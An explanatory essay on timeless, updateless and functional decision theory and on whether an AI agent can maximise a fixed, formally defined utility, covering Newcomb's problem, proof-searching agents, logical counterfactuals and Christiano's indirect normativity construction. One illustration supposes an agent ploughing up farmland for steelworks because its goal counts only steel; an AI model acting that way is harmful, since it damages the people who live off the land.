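# Can an agent with a timeless decision theory safely maximise a fixed, formally defined utility?

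## The agent, its goal and the two questions

Decision theory studies how an agent, human or artificial, ought to choose, given its goal and beliefs. *A* decision theory is a particular rule for turning that goal and those beliefs into a choice. Timeless decision theory (TDT) is one such rule. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), written for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent that follows TDT chooses as if it were fixing the output of the computation it runs wherever that computation appears, whether in its own hardware, in a copy, or in the reasoning of someone trying to predict it.

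Some proposals for a safe artificial agent combine a rule of this family with an unusual goal. The designers define a single number in advance, using a program or a set of axioms, and the agent must act so that the number is high. This at first seems attractive for safety, since a mathematical definition has no dial or sensor for the agent to tamper with. But a fully defined number already has its value, just as the millionth decimal of pi does, so it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to make it high.

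### Expected utility and the problems that divide the theories

An agent's goal usually takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome and a higher number to the outcomes the agent prefers. Utility need not track money. crazy88, in *Decision Theory FAQ*, a 2013 introduction with two authors, gives the case of a person with no savings who can have a million dollars for certain or an even chance of three million. Suppose that for her nothing has utility 0, one million has 1000 and three million has 1500. The certain million then has an expected utility of 1 × 1000 = 1000, and the gamble has 0.5 × 1500 + 0.5 × 0 = 750. She should take the million, although the gamble pays more dollars on average. In general the agent scores each action *a* by adding up, over all outcomes *o*,

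EU(a) = Σ P(o, if the agent does a) × U(o),

and takes the action with the highest score.

Yudkowsky points out in *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* that nearly all decision theories share this formula. They differ over how to calculate the probability in it, and so over what "if the agent does *a*" should mean. In ordinary choices, the different readings give the same answer.

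Newcomb's problem shows the difference between them. The physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version with exact odds, in which utility is measured in dollars. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and a closed box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B only if she predicted that the agent would take only B. The predictor has since left, and B is already either full or empty.

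Evidential decision theory reads the "if" as an ordinary conditional probability, so it values an action by how good the news would be that the agent had taken it. Given that she took only B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 here, evidently a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same odds a few pages later.) Given that she took both, her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential agent therefore takes only B.

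Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action physically causes. Its choice can't change what is in B, so it assigns the same probability *p* to the box being full for both actions. Taking only B is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. The causal agent therefore takes both. The predictor will normally have foreseen this and left B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

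A TDT agent also takes only B, but for a different reason. The predictor made her forecast by working out what the agent's decision procedure would return. When the agent imagines that procedure returning "only B", it must also imagine the forecast changing, just as one cannot imagine a sum having a different answer on only one of two calculators. The agent again compares $990,000 with $11,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the smoking lesion problem to show that TDT and evidential decision theory can disagree. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, a lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. An evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Causal and TDT agents both smoke, because whether they have the lesion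 doesn't depend on any prediction of their decision. They therefore assign the same chance of cancer to either action, and smoking gives them an extra $1,000.

The remaining problem is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one program. The copies receive the same input and cannot communicate, and each copy's utility depends only on its own winnings.

| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
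|---|---|---|
| **This copy cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **This copy defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal agent holds the other copy's move fixed, sees that defecting pays $1,000 more in either column, and defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets $1,000. An evidential agent cooperates because its own cooperation would be good evidence that its copy cooperates too. A TDT agent cooperates because both copies run the same computation, which will give the same answer in both places. This rules out the two mixed cells of the table, so each copy gets $1,000,000 if the answer is to cooperate and $1,000 if it is to defect.

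The winnings alone don't show that the causal agents are wrong. Their defenders say that Newcomb's predictor simply pays people to be irrational, and that the causal agent does the best she can with the boxes she finds. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that, for any rule, someone could build a problem that rewards it, even a rule of picking the action that comes first in the alphabet. But they answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to *what* the agent chooses, not to how she chooses it. They also argue from promises. Before the prediction, a causal agent would gladly bind herself to take only B, since the promise would cause the predictor to fill it, but she would have no reason to bind herself not to smoke. So the two problems differ by her own standards, and a theory that treats them alike has missed something. This seems the stronger of the two replies, though it shows only that a causal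 agent would want to *become* someone who takes one box. Some causal theorists accept that and still take both boxes once the prediction has been made.

### TDT, UDT and FDT

The predictor and the copy both involve logical dependence, where one mathematical fact, such as the output of a program, follows from another, such as the agent's choice. An agent has acausal influence when it makes a difference through logical dependence with no causal path. We call theories TDT-style if they count these consequences as well as causal ones. There are three main TDT-style theories.

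To explain TDT, Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, in Mongolia and on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. A person could know the complete physical state of each and not yet know what either will display, but still be sure that the displays will match. A standard causal diagram cannot represent this, because full knowledge of the two starting states should make the displays independent. Yudkowsky adds a node for the unknown result of the abstract multiplication, with an arrow to each display. A TDT agent includes its own decision in the diagram as a node of the same kind. To assess an action, it sets the node to that action, follows the arrows to everything the computation affects, and adds up the expected utility. The agent updates its beliefs on what it has observed before it compares actions. The theory has gaps, some of which Yudkowsky had already listed in a forum post, *Ingredients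 of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). He had no general method for drawing the arrows when one program reasons about another without simulating it step by step.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) drops the updating. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, takes the standpoint of a program that receives an input X, containing all its memories and sense data, and must return an output Y. Its designer has given it a list of programs that might describe the world, and a utility function over the ways in which those programs could run. For each possible Y, a subroutine that Dai calls "mathematical intuition" estimates how all of them would run if the agent answered X with Y. The agent returns the Y with the highest expected utility. At no point does it delete the worlds that its observations rule out. A world that never presents it with X, and does not otherwise depend on its answer to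 X, contributes the same amount to every option and so drops out of the comparison by itself. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the first version as

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E),

where E is one way for all the listed programs to run and M is the probability that the mathematical intuition gives it. In Dai's improved version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a policy, a complete plan that says what to do for each possible observation. It finds the best policy once, from its prior beliefs, and afterwards only looks up what the policy prescribes for the input at hand.

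A UDT agent uses its observations, since its policy can prescribe different actions for different inputs. In one of Dai's examples, the agent has to give the probability that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red, when the urn starts with five red balls and five white. The best policy gives 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball has been drawn, the same answers an agent that updates would give. The two agents differ when the payoff also depends on what the agent would have done after seeing something else, as in counterfactual mugging. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* similarly says that a TDT agent that updates does well when its payoff depends only on its response to the inputs it actually received, while an updateless agent also does well when its responses to other inputs matter.

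Functional decision theory (FDT) is a later statement of what TDT and UDT share, in terms that academic philosophers could compare with the older theories. Yudkowsky and Soares define it by analogy with causal decision theory. A causal agent asks what would change if its physical act were different; an FDT agent asks what would change if the mathematical function behind its act had a different output. They write the rule as

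FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)),

where P holds the agent's beliefs, G is a map of what depends on what, x is the observation, V is the utility of the outcome, and "do" means setting a variable by hand and letting the consequences run along G. The observation x appears only in the name of the variable that the agent sets. In this respect FDT follows UDT and departs from TDT. The printed formula selects single actions, although the authors say in a footnote that they prefer to select policies. Dai and Soares disagree about the map. According to a remark by Soares in the forum entry *updateless decision theory*, Dai does not endorse this use of causal graphs and hopes for something closer to evidential conditioning, with probabilities for mathematical statements as well as physical ones.

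Either way, the agent faces a difficulty that causal decision theory avoids. A function that returns "cooperate" on some input does so by logical necessity, so an agent that asks what would happen if the function returned "defect" on that input is asking about something impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call finding G from experience perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

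### A goal that is one number

An ordinary utility function takes an outcome as input and returns a number. A constant utility is a single number with a fixed definition and no inputs. Yudkowsky draws a parallel distinction between algorithms and computations. The algorithm "multiply by 987" gives a result that depends on its input, as a utility function does. The computation "678 × 987" has no inputs, like a constant utility, and its only result is 669,186, whether or not anyone has worked it out.

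Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, for example, can be written as a program that takes no input and contains a full copy of the agent's code. The program runs the code once, as the predictor, and puts 1,000,000 in box B if the answer is "only B". Then it runs the code again, as the agent, and adds up the contents of the boxes the agent takes. Both runs give the same answer, so the total is 1,000,000 if the agent takes only B and 1,000 if it takes both. Once the agent's code is written, the total is as definite as 678 × 987. If the agent's goal is that total, it can no longer compare a million-dollar outcome with a thousand-dollar outcome by putting each into a function, because the goal's definition takes no input. Dai's design comes close to this kind of goal, since his agent already cares only about how certain programs run.

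A designer may use axioms instead of a program to define the utility. Dai mentions preferences over sentences of a formal set theory as one possibility.

*Axioms* are sentences in a formal language that one accepts as starting points, without proof. The Peano axioms, for instance, describe the whole numbers and how to add and multiply them. Axioms can define a number by stating conditions that only that number meets.

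In logic, a *theory* is a set of axioms together with every sentence that follows from them. This is not the meaning of "theory" in "decision theory". If the axioms contradict one another, then in standard logic every sentence follows from them, and the theory is useless as a guide.

A *proof* of a sentence is a finite list of sentences ending with that sentence, in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A simple program can check whether a list is a proof, so an agent can be built to search for proofs of sentences such as "if this program returns *a*, the utility is 1,000,000" and act on what it finds.

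The *universal prior*, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is a probability distribution over data that gives more weight to data that shorter programs produce. One can picture a general-purpose computer running a program whose bits come from coin tosses. Each extra bit halves the program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. No computer can calculate the distribution exactly, but a definition can still refer to it. Paul Christiano's proposal for a formally defined goal does this to pick out a particular human mind from data.

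### Two questions, and a test for where a fault lies

A constant utility raises two questions. Can an agent maximise a number whose value is fixed before the agent acts? And can its decision theory make the agent behave badly regardless of how the constant is defined?

An agent's goal and its decision theory are separate, because a goal does not determine behaviour by itself. Suppose the program in the dilemma between copies has the goal of winning as much money for itself as it can, and a correct description of the game. With the same goal and knowledge, it defects and gets $1,000 if it follows causal decision theory, but cooperates and gets $1,000,000 if it follows TDT. In Yudkowsky's view, causal and evidential theorists likewise disagree about probabilities, not ends. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who similarly holds that the rival theories share an account of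 value but disagree about the standpoint from which an agent should evaluate its actions. So a designer who had written the perfect goal would still have to choose a decision theory, and could choose a bad one.

When an agent of this kind goes wrong, the fault may lie in its decision theory or its goal. To find out which, we can keep the decision theory and replace the goal with another under which the actions still differ in value. If the fault remains, it belongs to the decision theory.

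We can test whether a fault lies in an agent's goal or its decision theory by changing the goal and keeping the decision theory fixed. Suppose an agent ploughs up farmland to make room for steelworks because its utility counts only tonnes of steel. If its utility also counted the people who live off the land, it would stop, so the fault lies in the goal. The new goal must lack the suspected defect, because changing steel to copper would leave the farms just as badly off and prove nothing about the decision theory. Now suppose a causal agent faces Newcomb's problem, and the boxes hold doses of vaccine that it wants for a hospital. It takes both boxes and brings back a thousand doses, whereas an agent that took only box B would almost always have brought back a million. The loss is the same for any goal that values the contents of the boxes, so if this is a fault, it is in the decision theory.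 A causal theorist will deny that it is a fault, and the test cannot settle that dispute because it shows only where a fault would lie. The actions must also still differ in value under the new goal. If the agent cared nothing for the contents of the boxes, it would do equally well taking one or two, and any decision theory would look faultless.

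## How a choice can affect a number that is already fixed

When Newcomb's problem is written as a program that contains the agent's code, the program's text already determines whether it outputs 1,000,000 or 1,000. An agent trying to maximise that output therefore seems unable to affect it.

The same worry arises for any agent in a deterministic world, whatever its goal, though it is more obvious when the utility is a constant. Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) that a deterministic decision procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action, so it is unclear in what sense it could have taken another.

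### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev (2010) answered the puzzle in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* with a small design that builds on ideas of Yudkowsky, Dai and Vladimir Nesov. It has two programs that take no input. The program world() computes a utility, and to do so it runs agent(), which returns a whole number representing an action. The agent has the full text of both programs, so it has complete information about its situation. It must make world() return as much as possible, and the same method must work for many worlds that its designer has never seen.

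The agent proceeds in three steps:

1. It searches through all proofs up to some fixed length and collects every theorem of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u".
2. When the search is over, it picks the theorem with the largest u.
3. It returns the a from that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, let 1 stand for taking only box B and 2 for taking both boxes. The world program is then:

```
world():
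    B = 0 if agent() is 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    return B + 1,000 if agent() is 2, otherwise B
```

Suppose that agent() = 1. Then B is 1,000,000 and the program returns 1,000,000. Suppose instead that agent() = 2. Then B is 0 and the program returns 1,000. Both derivations are proofs, and neither requires the agent to examine its own code, because it only substitutes a number wherever world() calls agent(). The search therefore finds "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". The agent returns 1 because that gives the larger utility. When world() runs, it calls the same code, gets 1 both times, and returns 1,000,000.

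The number never changed. It was 1,000,000 from the moment the two programs were written, because agent() contains a search that ends in 1. If the designer had written an agent that always returns 2, world() would have returned 1,000. Slepnev suggests judging agents by comparing what world() returns with different versions of agent() inside it. Strictly speaking, the designer is then comparing two constants, since the text of the program has changed. Each agent has only one constant, and it maximises that constant by being the kind of program that makes it high.

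### Why the false premise does no harm

The agent's use of conditionals about actions it doesn't take needs defending, because in standard logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since the agent returns 1, the sentence "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000" is true, but so is "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5,000,000". If the search found the second sentence, the agent would take both boxes and get 1,000.

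A commenter under Slepnev's post explained why this cannot happen here. Assume that the agent's axioms are consistent, and call the action it returns x and the other action y. If the agent had proved two different utilities for y, it could also prove that y leads to a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so it could prove that y yields more than anything it had found for x. It would have picked that claim and returned y. But it returned x, so it cannot have proved two utilities for y. It cannot have proved two for x either, because agent() = x is true and the axioms would then be inconsistent. The agent therefore finds at most one utility for each action. In Newcomb's problem it easily finds the two theorems above, so there are no others for it to find, and it returns 1.

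The argument also requires that the agent have enough of its search left to draw the further conclusion from the contradiction. If it does, each action appears to the agent to lead to one consistent outcome, although all but one of the actions are logically impossible. Slepnev offers this as an account of "could".

The agent cannot use the same argument to prove that it will return 1, because the argument assumes that the agent's axioms are consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system such as Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The design therefore depends on the agent not knowing its decision in advance. If it proved early on that it would return 1, and had time left to search, it could use the false premise that it returns 2 to prove that returning 2 pays any sum.

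The guarantee covers only the action the agent takes. Suppose the search finds only "if agent() = 1, then world() = 5" and "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000". The agent will return 2 and world() will return 1,000. Nothing in the argument shows that returning 1 would have brought 5, and it isn't obvious what that claim would mean. The first theorem may be provable only because the agent does not return 1, and such spurious proofs can lead an agent to choose badly. Slepnev calls the design completely impractical, since no real machine could list all the proofs. He wanted to show that an agent with perfect knowledge of its own code can still weigh alternatives, and the construction does show this for a case like Newcomb's problem.

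### Why the definition matters and the value does not

Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, argues that the calls to agent() in Slepnev's program misleadingly look like inputs. One could replace each call with the agent's full code, and then no single part of the program would be where the choice goes in.

He makes the point with world2(), a variant of the program in which the predictor runs agent2(), which returns the same number as agent() but may otherwise differ from it. An agent that looked for its own name in world2() would find it only where the program adds up the boxes taken. If it treated that as its only point of influence and held agent2() fixed, it would reason like a causal agent and take both boxes for the extra 1,000. To choose well, it must first prove that agent() = agent2(). It can then derive the same two theorems as before.

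Nesov concludes that a designer should not write the dependence on the agent's action into the problem. A version that takes the action as an input describes the same situation, but people are then tempted to treat that input as more important than the prediction. He would rather include the agent's code in the problem without marking where it is, and let the agent work out for itself what depends on its decision. Such an agent has what he calls ambient control, meaning that it influences whatever follows from its decision rather than acting from a particular location.

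*Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs*, a forum post from 2012, uses this idea to explain causal decision theory. It divides an agent into a part that simulates other programs and a part that looks for proofs that two programs return the same result. A causal agent has only the simulator. It can't finish simulating a copy of itself, because the copy would also be simulating it, so it treats the copy's output as an independent unknown and defects. A UDT agent has both parts. The post proposes that the proof-finding part could work by comparing source code, but one commenter thought this was too weak. To show that f() + g() equals g() + f() when both programs are too long to run, the agent needs general facts about addition as well as the source code.

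Nesov argues that a decision can settle an output that is "already" determined, because a program can determine its output without the agent being able to work out what that output is. The agent knows some truths about the program and can derive others. It usually can't derive the sentence "agent() = 1", but it can make that sentence true or false by acting. Whatever follows from the sentence becomes true along with it, including "world() = 1,000,000" in Newcomb's problem. This is the agent's acausal influence over the program.

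The constant need not be the output of a program, because the agent only has to prove things from its definition, not run it. Nesov therefore defined the constant with axioms. These extend a theory such as Peano arithmetic or set theory by defining two new symbols, A for the agent's actual action and U for its actual utility. Nesov calls the axioms that define U the agent's *preference*. The agent searches for theorems of the form "if A = a, then U = u". The axioms might define a real number that no program could compute exactly, as long as the agent can rank the possible values. LessWrong Wiki's *Ambient decision theory* describes the agent as controlling which mathematical structure a fixed definition picks out. The designer must still list the possible actions in a form that the agent can carry out, such as "1" and "2", because the symbol A stands for the right action but does not identify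 it.

Two definitions with the same value show why the agent must work from the definition:

- U₁ is the number that world() returns.
- U₂ is the number 1,000 × 1,000.

When a proof-searching agent with the goal U₁ is inside world(), U₁ and U₂ both equal 1,000,000. The agent proves that U₁ is 1,000,000 if it returns 1 and 1,000 if it returns 2, so it takes only box B. If its goal is U₂ instead, it can prove that U₂ is 1,000,000 without assuming anything about its own action, so it proves the same utility for both actions and has no reason to prefer either. A number that the agent can influence can therefore equal one that it can't, and the two differ only in how they are defined. The definition of U₁ names the agent, but the agent could influence the number just as well if the definition called only agent2(), once it had proved that the two programs return the same value.

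With the goal U₁, the agent must also not learn the value before it decides. Suppose it had proved that world() = 1,000,000 and still had time to search. It has also proved that returning 2 would make world() = 1,000. Returning 2 would contradict these results, so the agent could prove that returning 2 yields any amount, and it would return 2. Then world() would return 1,000, and the agent would have proved a falsehood. So if its axioms are sound, it will not find the value until its search is nearly over.

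Nesov also shows how to recover an ordinary utility function from a constant utility U. It is a function F for which the agent can prove that F(A) = U and can also prove the value of F(a) for each possible action a. In Newcomb's problem, F(1) is 1,000,000 and F(2) is 1,000. The second condition is needed because a function that returned U whatever the action would meet the first without helping the agent choose. Any two functions that meet both conditions must have the same value for each possible action, since otherwise the agent could derive a contradiction from taking that action. A designer who writes down a single number therefore also specifies a function of the agent's actions, provided the agent can find the proofs. For U₂, this function has the same value for every action.

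### Setting the output of a computation by hand

TDT and FDT use a diagram instead of a proof to work out what depends on the agent's choice. The agent directly sets the node for its own computation and follows the arrows from it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats this node as the only cause of the agent's action. For each possible output, the agent revises its beliefs about the other decision functions that are correlated with its own, and about everything those functions control.

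*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) notes that the forecast in Newcomb's problem changes with the node, because FDT assumes the predictor's accurate model contains the same decision function as the agent.

The agent holds fixed whatever does not depend on the function. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators that both happen to be pink. If one had been green, the other would still be pink, so their colours are correlated without either depending on the other. But if 678 × 987 had a different result, both displays would change. This second kind of link doesn't require a shared history, so two species that had separately arrived at the same decision theory would also have it.

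The diagram handles chance better than the search for proofs does. If a predictor is right only 99% of the time, there may be no theorem giving the exact payoff of taking one box. In simple cases a designer can avoid this problem by having world() return an expected value, here 990,000 or 11,000, but someone must work out the probabilities beforehand. The diagram's disadvantage is that someone has to draw it, and Soares and Fallenstein explain why nobody knows how to do that in general.

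The first difficulty is that a detailed model of the world contains molecules, not algorithms. To draw the diagram, the agent must identify the physical processes that run its own algorithm, even if the algorithm is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Finding every exact copy is still not enough. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the diagram, his move should depend partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance, and the agent would have to discover this structure itself. It is even harder to say how the diagram should represent an opponent who acts on a rough mental model of the agent. Even if the diagram had all the right nodes, there is no agreed rule for how a change to one should affect the rest.

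A search for proofs avoids much of this. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe, the agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome under consideration. The agent needs no separate method for locating itself in the world, because any proof about what a policy leads to must already include that step. But both methods require the agent to work out what would follow if a computation gave an output that it does not give, and neither provides a general way to do so.

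### What follows from an impossible output

A *counterpossible* is a statement about what would be the case if something impossible were true. "If agent() had returned 2, world() would have returned 1,000" is one, because agent() returns 1 as a matter of logic. On the most familiar account, all counterpossibles are true, since there is no possible situation in which the premise holds and the conclusion fails. That account would make every action equally good. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a 2020 paper defending FDT, Levinstein and Soares accept that a full statement of the theory needs an account on which only some counterpossibles are true. They and others call such statements *logical counterfactuals*.

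jackmastermind, in *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, shows how little the premise settles by itself. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. If we read this literally and keep the other rules of arithmetic, we can subtract 1048 from both sides and find that 6288 is not equal to 6288. A few more steps show that no number equals itself. We could instead suppose that addition has an exception. Then the rest of arithmetic may survive, but we have to decide how far the exception goes, and nothing in the premise tells us. An agent that imagines its own program returning something else is in the same position. It wants the change to reach the predictor's forecast and to leave the rest of mathematics alone.

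Proofs do not supply the missing rule. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a program that has three options, worth 3, 2 and 1, and always returns the option worth 1. We would like to say that its best choice would have been the option worth 3, but their proof-searching procedure may name the option worth 2. We can prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return the option worth 2. Since anything follows from a false premise, we can also prove that if the program returns that option, the outcome is worth 3.

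When the procedure evaluates *itself*, this cannot happen. If it proved that it would not select some policy, it would then select that policy, which is impossible if arithmetic is consistent. So an agent of this kind, reasoning about its own output in a deterministic world, provably picks the best policy for which it can prove an outcome. The same method fails when used to work out what any other program would have achieved by choosing differently. Slepnev noticed this limit in 2010, when he wrote that his agent would "fail miserably" if it reasoned about another agent in the same way.

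The gap is easier to see when the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. Dai's agent uses a "mathematical intuition" module to estimate the results of its actions. Another commenter under Slepnev's post showed that we can't judge such a module by how often the statements it rates as probable are true. Suppose world() returns 1,000 if the agent returns 1, and 5 if it returns 2. A bad module gives 99% probability to "if agent() = 1, then world() = 1" and to "if agent() = 2, then world() = 5". The agent therefore returns 2 and gets 5. Both statements are now true, the first because its premise is false. To explain the module's error, we have to say that returning 1 *would* have brought 1,000, and we have no theory for such statements.

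Soares and Fallenstein consider having the agent condition on its own output, as an evidential agent conditions on its act. But any output that a deterministic program does not give has probability zero, and ordinary conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. They thought a theory of logical uncertainty, which would specify how confident to be in mathematical statements one has not yet proved, might help. No satisfactory theory existed when they wrote.

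Alexander Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, doubts in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the problem is as serious as either side believes. He points out that "the agent's decision algorithm" can pick out different algorithms in different possible situations, just as "the winner of the election" can pick out different people. A person who doesn't know which algorithm she uses can therefore suppose that her algorithm recommends one box by supposing that she has a different algorithm, which is possible. Kocurek thinks this reading is enough to make FDT take one box in Newcomb's problem. But it doesn't help an agent that is certain which function it computes, and he names artificial agents with access to their source code as the likely exception. Slepnev's agent has that access by design.

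*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) has a similar limit. It treats the agent's decision theory as a variable that could have been set differently. The theory's effect on the forecast ranges from none to fully determining it, in which case the predictor expects a causal agent to take both boxes and an evidential agent to take one. Because the agent could have had another theory, this approach doesn't require supposing anything impossible, and it gives a clear way to rank theories from outside. But an agent that already knows its own program still has to work out what would happen if that same program returned something else.

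Kocurek argues that the problem is solvable for agents of this kind, and he answers a worry raised by Wolfgang Schwarz, another philosopher critical of FDT. An agent that supposes a contradiction is true seems to give probability 1 to both a sentence and its negation, but the axioms of probability require the two to add up to 1. Kocurek replies that "not" has two meanings here. The theorist who states the axioms uses the ordinary "not" throughout, while the agent, within its supposition, may use one that works differently. The theorist's probabilities can then obey the axioms even though the agent supposes something it would express as a contradiction. To judge a counterpossible, the agent looks for reinterpretations of its terms that make the premise true and checks whether they also make the conclusion true. Kocurek admits that his account does not specify which reinterpretations are reasonable,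 and working that out is most of the designer's problem.

A recent forum post, *Operationalizing FDT*, starts from the decision instead. Its main example is Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller stranded in the desert gets a lift to town only if the driver correctly foresees that he will pay on arrival. The post values the rescue at 1,000 and the payment at 1, so a traveller whose algorithm pays gets 999 and one whose algorithm refuses gets 0. When he reaches town, though, he has already seen that the driver rescued him, which is a consequence of the output he is now choosing. This never happens with physical causes, because the effects of an act lie in the future, where nobody has observed them. An agent can therefore set a node by hand in two ways, either keeping or forgetting its observations of the node's consequences, and the two give different results only when the dependence is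 logical. The traveller must use the second way, forgetting that he was rescued, in order to pay.

The post then proposes to decide whether one mathematical fact counts as a cause of another by checking which facts are independent of each other once a third is known, as statisticians do when they look for causes in data. The agent would need to be uncertain about the facts, so it might have to return to an earlier state of its reasoning, before it had worked them out. Alternatively, it could ask how much a proof of one fact would help it find a proof of the other, which would make sense even for facts it already knew. This proposal is more specific than anything in the 2014 paper, but the procedure at the end of the post still has a step that relies on the analyst's intuition, as the post acknowledges.

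### When two systems run the same computation

This assumes that there is a fact about whether the predictor or the twin runs the agent's computation. In a 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there may be no such fact, because a physical process is only a series of physical states, and which function it computes depends on how someone interprets them. Suppose the agent's code uses 1 for taking only B and 2 for taking both boxes, while the predictor's device prints 2 to forecast only B and 1 to forecast both. The device and the agent compute different functions if we go by the numbers themselves, but the same function if we go by what the numbers mean to the predictor. If only convention decides between these readings, then what FDT recommends also seems to be only a matter of convention.

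Defenders of FDT accept part of this objection. Levinstein and Soares say that the theory needs a notion of similarity between algorithms and does not yet have one. Soares adds that much less has to match than the objection suggests. A predictor might easily foresee that a person would take one box without knowing what picture she would draw if asked, because only a small part of her mind makes the choice about the boxes, and its reasoning is simple enough to occur in many places. Other defenders say that an intuitive idea of similarity can guide people's thinking before anyone has defined it. That is reasonable advice for people, but it doesn't help a designer who has to program the theory into a machine.

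The reversed device itself is not a serious difficulty for an agent that searches for proofs, because the agent does not need to decide whether the device runs "the same" computation. It can prove that the device prints 2 exactly when agent() returns 1 and, from the text of world(), that box B is then full. Both theorems hold whichever function we say the device computes.

Partial similarity is harder to handle. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* considers two agents that approximate FDT, as any real machine would have to, using similar but not identical algorithms. If each agent imagines changing only its own algorithm's output, the other's output may not change with it, so each may defect. The post concludes that the agent should instead use conditional probabilities for logical facts, so that its own cooperation counts as evidence about similar algorithms. That would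 restore cooperation, but Soares and Fallenstein had already warned that conditioning on one's own output might bring back the problems of evidential decision theory. The proposal would at least need a way to ensure that the agent still smokes in the smoking lesion problem.

A constant utility has an advantage over goals that concern the physical world, because nobody has to interpret a physical process to settle what the number depends on. The text of world2() is mathematics, so whether agent2() returns what agent() returns has one answer, even if the agent never finds it. MacAskill's objection applies again when the definition must identify something physical, such as a particular human brain, because someone must then say which computation that brain is running.

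## Writing the goal as a program or as axioms

Paul Christiano's attempt to turn human values into a constant utility starts from one particular human brain. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) gives a mathematical version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity, in which the designer defines the goal as whatever an idealised process of human reflection would conclude. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an agent pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI. He told readers of the forum LessWrong that they wouldn't want to run an AI with this goal, but that a precise definition would at least allow precise objections.

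### Christiano's construction

The definition has two main parts, H and T. H is a mathematical description of a real person's brain. The designers collect detailed data about the person, such as brain scans, and define H as the simplest system that matches the data, according to *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book. Nobody has to find this system, because the definition only has to specify the result of an exhaustive search.

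T is a computer with no limits on memory or running time. Christiano thought the standard mathematical definition of a Turing machine would be enough, or a formal specification of the Python language with unlimited memory. In outline, the utility is then:

```
U():
    H = the simplest system that matches the brain data
    T = a computer with unlimited memory
    let H enter programs into T and read the results
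    return the number that H finally submits
```

Christiano expected the person to begin by using T to create pleasant surroundings, and then company, either copies of herself or other people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. Together they could reflect for as long as they liked before submitting the number. She might accidentally start a program that never ends, in which case U() would never return anything. Stopping every program after, say, a million years could guard against this, but no fixed limit could protect her completely, because Christiano wanted her eventually to be able to run programs of any length.

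In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano said that the process probably just returns a number, which the agent tries to control, although some summaries say that the person reports a utility function. The number can still reflect a judgement about our world, because people with unlimited computing power could simulate the agent and see what it does. Suppose they would return 0.9 if the agent cured a disease and 0.1 if it ploughed up farmland for steelworks. Then U is 0.9 if the agent's code returns "cure" and 0.1 if it returns "plough", just as the total in Newcomb's problem depends on code that appears inside the program. A causal agent would have no reason to prefer either action, since neither has a physical effect on a calculation that nobody runs. The construction therefore needs a TDT-style agent, and Christiano assumed in the discussion that the agent would follow UDT.

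One commenter compared the arrangement to a trade. The agent can act in our world, but it cares only about the number the simulated people return. They care about what happens in our world and can influence it only by choosing that number. If each side can work out what the other will do, the agent looks after our world and the simulated people return a high number.

A designer could instead use a function that scores possible worlds. *Indirect decision theory* defines a world's utility as how good the author would judge it to be after idealised reflection. The author notes that the designer must still say what "if the agent does *a*" means, and proposes delegating that question to AI too. In Christiano's version, the simulated people can decide which worlds to count and how, because the definition uses only the final number they produce. Another commenter doubted that a single number could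 carry enough information, and thought the goal would have to include the process of observing the world.

### Whether the simulated person would answer well

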